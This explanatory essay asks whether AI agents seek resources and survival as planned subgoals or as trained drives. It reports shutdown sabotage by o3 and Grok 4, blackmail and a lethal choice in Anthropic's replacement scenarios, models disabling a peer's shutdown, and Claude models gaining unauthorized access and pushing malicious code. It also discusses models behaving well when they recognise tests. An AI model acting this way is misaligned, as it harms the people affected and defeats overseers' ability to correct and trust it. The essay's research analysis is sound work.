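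Designers can avoid some of these loops by rewarding an agent for progress and taking back the same amount when it retreats, so that going in circles earns nothing. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to add rewards for progress without changing which behaviour is best. LeCun's suggestion of adding terms to the objective when bad behaviour appears could also fix a particular case, but Marklund and colleagues expect that another rewarded means might then cause trouble and need its own fix.

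Natural selection has also made some means to reproduction rewarding in themselves. Marklund and colleagues cite work on evolved reward functions that explains why desires for food and play seem to be hardwired, although they contribute only indirectly to reproduction. Rewarding these means helps an animal learn faster than rewarding it only for having descendants. A well-fed person who eats a second dessert is much like the agent in the instrumental state, since both enjoy a reward for something that was useful only as a step towards something else.

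### Between planned and installed

Planned subgoals and selected drives are two ends of a range, and rechecking largely determines where an agent falls. Suppose a resource stops being useful for 1,000 steps while an agent is seeking it. The share of those steps the agent spends seeking it corresponds to *f*, the chance of seeking when seeking doesn't help.

| How often the agent rechecks | Share of useless steps spent seeking |
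|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | 0.5% |
| Every 100 steps | 5% |
| Every 1,000 steps | 50% |
| Never | 100% |

A planner that thinks quickly and has few other plans depending on the resource belongs near the top of the table, while one that has organised most of its activities around the resource belongs further down. A beaver that builds over a loudspeaker is at the bottom, but a sunbird in a familiar field may be near the top, because selection has given it a cue that serves as an easy and fairly accurate check. The sunbird can therefore be more context-sensitive than a planner that seldom rechecks its plans.

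The table applies only if each check compares the resource with something else the agent wants. An agent can come to want the resource for itself, either through experience, as in Mill's example, or because of a faulty reward. It will then find a reason to continue however often it checks.

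## What AI systems do when the payoff changes

While a resource is useful, an agent that wants it for its own sake behaves much like one that wants it only as a means to another goal. To tell them apart, researchers have to make the resource, or at least more of it, useless and see whether the agent stops seeking it. Some early agents trained on computer games failed this test. Language models have mostly done better, but some of their most serious recent failures have been of a different kind.

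### More keys than chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to steer a mouse through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always worth having. The researchers then put the network in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

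With ten keys and five chests, for example, five keys were enough to open every chest. The agent routinely made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. Unlike outcome devaluation, this test left the value of the reward unchanged and only made the extra keys useless.

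The training mazes had given the agent little reason to learn the difference between valuing only chests and valuing keys as well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares an agent of each kind. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, the two behave almost identically, because both seek every key and then open chests. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours to collect them.

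Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents shows that such behaviour can be far from planning. They trained it on a game in which a coin always lay against a wall at the right-hand end. One part of the agent chose actions, and another estimated the value of each position, with the highest estimate just in front of the wall. The researchers then made the wall passable. A planner relying on those estimates would have stopped in front of it, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Training had left it with a disposition to move right that its own value estimates didn't support.

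When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, which largely corrected the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar effect in a game where an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. A shield and a monster destroy each other when they collide, so shields become useless once the monsters are gone. In 200-step games, agents trained on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. Agents trained on 100-step games had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

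Thorstad argues that systems trained on nearly every area of human knowledge are unlikely to repeat the mouse's mistake. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it answered that hoarding keys would be counterproductive because only chests scored points. The experiments on variety support him, but they suggest that variety helps most when training often includes situations in which the means doesn't lead to the end. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the reward was always somewhere in a region around the upper right corner. The agent improved as they enlarged the region, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

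GPT-4o's answer is weaker support because Manusky's overtrained mice also knew what their lever was for and still misused it. Testing Thorstad's reply requires putting language models in situations where they can act.

### Four explanations for resisting shutdown

Most of the relevant experiments concern shutdown. When a language model resists shutdown, there are at least four possible explanations:

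- It is planning, having worked out that it can't finish its task if someone switches it off.
- Its training left a disposition to stay on, whatever the task.
- It is imitating human text, which is full of characters who fight to survive.
- It is confused about what its instructions mean or which of them comes first.

Three changes to a test would help separate these explanations. The table shows how each change should affect the resistance if only one explanation is true.

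| Change to the test | Planning | Disposition to stay on | Imitation | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Stops | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Shutdown no longer loses any work, but the instructions are the same | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| The same facts appear in dull, unfamiliar terms | Continues | Continues | Weakens | Continues |

The three changes would produce a different set of results under each explanation, so a researcher who made all three could tell the explanations apart. Several explanations may well apply to a real model at once.

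### A maths test with an off switch

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test in which the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown would prevent it from finishing. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions and counted how often it still requested the next problem, or accepted the shutdown when no problems were left.

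| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that allowing a shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times each in the last three conditions, and both always complied.

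The team counted every response outside the 7% as a failure, including trying to submit the answers early or save them, so the other 93% of Gemini's runs weren't necessarily sabotage. In runs with an advance instruction to allow the shutdown, the failures included both looking around the file system and trying to disable the shutdown script.

The last condition tests LeCun's coffee remark, and the result supports him, since these models stopped resisting once they had delivered their answers. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that situation is probably below about 0.3%.

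This result counts against a strong disposition to stay on, but either planning or confusion could explain it. The DeepMind team favours confusion. In 33% of the failures, Gemini's written reasoning after the shutdown message raised the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% among failures that followed an instruction to allow the shutdown. One researcher compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is how to take it safely. But in every failure after that instruction, Gemini also wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least keep its progress, as we would expect of a planner.

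The team could have separated these two explanations by keeping the same instructions and having the computer save the answers automatically. A planner with no goal beyond the answers would then allow the shutdown, while a model that treated the situation as an escape room would keep looking for a way around it.

The experiment also does not rule out a weaker preference for survival. Gemini was told it would be wiped only in runs that also included a clear instruction to put shutdown first. When it had finished its task and had no such instruction, it faced an ordinary shutdown, which may not have seemed much of a threat. A stricter test would threaten to wipe a model that had finished its task and had no instruction about priorities. A trained habit of finishing tasks no matter what would be harder to detect because, like a planned subgoal, it would give the model no reason to resist once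 the task was done.

Palisade's own follow-up got less reassuring results. Its clearer instructions reduced resistance but often didn't eliminate it, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. In xAI's Grok 4, resistance rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own test, they worked less well than the team's own. The difference in wording may therefore explain much of the disagreement about Gemini and o3, but it doesn't explain Grok 4, which the DeepMind team didn't test. Palisade suggested that survival behaviour and ambiguity might both play a part but thought they couldn't be the whole explanation.

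In the comments on DeepMind's post, one critic argued that the model recognised that staying on would help with its task but gave priority to explicit instructions, so "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. He said that adding an instruction would fix each case as it arose, but not every other harmful subgoal that might prove useful. One of the researchers replied that this was only "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model protects itself for the sake of its current task. He thinks the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid if people can set that task in plain words and tell the model that certain limits always come first. The critic answered that the danger would be much the same, because a model could work out the value of staying on afresh in every session, and almost any task would lead it to that conclusion.

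They largely agreed that the model stops when it no longer has reasons to continue, so neither was describing a blind drive. They disagreed about whether people can control those reasons. The experiment supports the researcher's view for short maths tasks with a clear instruction. It doesn't show what would happen in longer tasks, where self-protection would be useful more often and people would find it harder to foresee every instruction they needed.

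### Threats of replacement

*Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study* describes a 2025 experiment in which a model attempted to blackmail an executive over an affair to prevent its own shutdown. Anthropic varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's new direction conflicted with the goal the model had been working towards. It found harmful behaviour in 16 leading models from several developers, and some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement even without a goal conflict.

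That last finding is the hardest for the planning explanation to account for. A planner that cares only about its task has no reason to prevent its replacement by a model that would do the task equally well. It might still resist if it doubted that its successor would do the task as well. Researchers could test this by making the successor demonstrably better at the task. If the model still resisted, planning towards the task would be a poor explanation.

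The behaviour could come from a disposition to stay running, but it could also come from imitation. An affair, a looming deadline and convenient incriminating evidence are familiar plot elements, and a model trained on human writing may continue the story as a novelist would. Rewriting the scenario as an ordinary maintenance record, with the same threat and leverage, would help show whether the familiar plot caused the behaviour.

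The results also varied greatly between models. LawAI reports that in the study's most extreme scenario, DeepSeek-R1 chose to kill the executive 94% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement. All large language models learn from a great deal of human text, so imitation alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Later training or differences in ability probably matter too. LawAI also argues that the models' written reasoning leaves little doubt that these were not innocent mistakes, which is evidence against simple confusion about the instructions. But a model could have understood its instructions and still believed that nobody real was in danger.

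There is some direct evidence that training affects these tendencies. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. But a model that states this preference may not act on it. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, a small model chose between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios, and the paper cautions that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

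Two lines of research from 2026 point in different directions. In one, another Google DeepMind team examined how much these results depend on prompts that stress the importance of the model's goal. Fortune (2026) reports that, without such language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The team also found that the prompts businesses use almost never contain it. One would expect this drop from a planner, since a model with a less important goal has less reason to protect itself. Imitation could produce the same result, because a prompt that puts the mission above everything else resembles the start of a story about a fanatical machine. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could raise the stakes of a task in plain figures, without dramatic language.

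In the other line of research, a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models would protect another model by interfering with its shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had previously had good interactions with. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the team's prompts did not stress the importance of any goal.

Protecting a peer seldom helps a model with its own task, so planning is a less natural explanation here than it was for the maths test. The researchers suggested in Fortune (2026) that models may have picked up the pattern from human data, since people protect their relatives and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A planner might also protect a peer that is a useful partner. A researcher could rule this out by using a peer the model would never deal with again, and could then compare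 that peer with ordinary software to see whether the protection depends on resemblance to a person.

### Seeking access that nobody granted

In the shutdown tests, a model could benefit from resisting only inside the test. In 2026, models also sought useful access outside a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model pressed a real developer to approve malicious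 code.

The most natural explanation is that the model was planning towards its task, because outside access could help it break into a network. But training on many such challenges could also have left it with a disposition to break into whatever is within reach, which would produce the same actions. To tell these explanations apart, testers could give the model an easier version of the task that it could solve quickly within the rules. A model that was planning would have no reason to involve outsiders, but one with the disposition would sometimes do so anyway.

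In four other incidents, confusion clearly played a part. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models were told in an evaluation that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They then gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company told Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position.

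A model that falsely believes nobody real is involved lacks the main reason not to break in. If it stops as soon as it learns that the systems belong to strangers, the misconfiguration largely explains its behaviour, but if it carries on, the false belief made little difference.

Thorstad's reply accounts for only some of these incidents. The mouse kept collecting keys that were no use to it. He was right to expect that broadly trained models would seldom do the same, since three of them stopped resisting shutdown every time their work was done. Grok 4's persistence and the blackmail without a conflict of goals may be exceptions. But Mythos 5 sought something that could help with its task and took it without permission. Understanding the task better doesn't prevent this, and could make it more likely by revealing more ways to gain an advantage. Thorstad also argues that no known example comes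 close to the scale needed for a catastrophe, and these incidents don't change that.

### From tests to deployment

If a model stops seeking resources when they no longer help, people can influence it by changing what helps. They can save its work before switching it off, give it a large enough budget that it has less reason to take more, or state clearly that shutdown comes first. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a clearer instruction raised compliance from 84% to 100%, whereas explaining the rules to the mouse could not have changed its behavior. The same sensitivity means that a user who tells a model that nothing matters more than its goal may make it resist shutdown again.

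Context-sensitivity also makes good behaviour in tests less informative. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a new model would seek power whenever that looked worthwhile, and a 90% chance that it never would. They run a series of independent tests and see no power-seeking. The table shows how they should update the 10%.

| Share of tests in which seeking looks worthwhile to the model | After 100 clean tests | After 500 clean tests |
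|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.07% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

A blind drive is easy to rule out because it would show up in the first test, whether or not seeking was worthwhile. But a planner could pass 500 tests without revealing anything if none of them offered it a real gain. A model that recognises a test may see no gain in misbehaving, since it can expect people to correct any misbehaviour they see. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar tests, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether improved training or awareness of being tested was responsible. Researchers could investigate this by taking models that behave equally well in obvious tests and comparing them on tasks they can't distinguish from ordinary work.

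Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of experience with earlier models. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low. Experience with earlier models is good evidence against a blind drive, but much weaker evidence about behaviour that appears only when there is more to gain. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, Anthropic had raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

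METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report.

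For the models of July 2026, this is a sensible basis for the judgement, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan poses little threat, whether it plans, imitates or follows a blind drive. It is less reassuring about later models. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged catastrophic risk to be low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

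A record of safe use can add some reassurance. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 in March and said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public deployment free of major incidents. Deployment is better evidence than a test the model can recognise, because the users and the work are real. But ordinary work seldom gives a model a chance to gain much power, so most of that work belongs near the top of the table.

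A weak model with a blind drive for power would keep trying to gain it and failing, and people would probably notice. A weak planner wouldn't try if it foresaw that it would fail. As its abilities improved, its chance of failure would fall until an attempt became worthwhile. This could happen without any change in its goals, and its earlier good behaviour would have given little warning.
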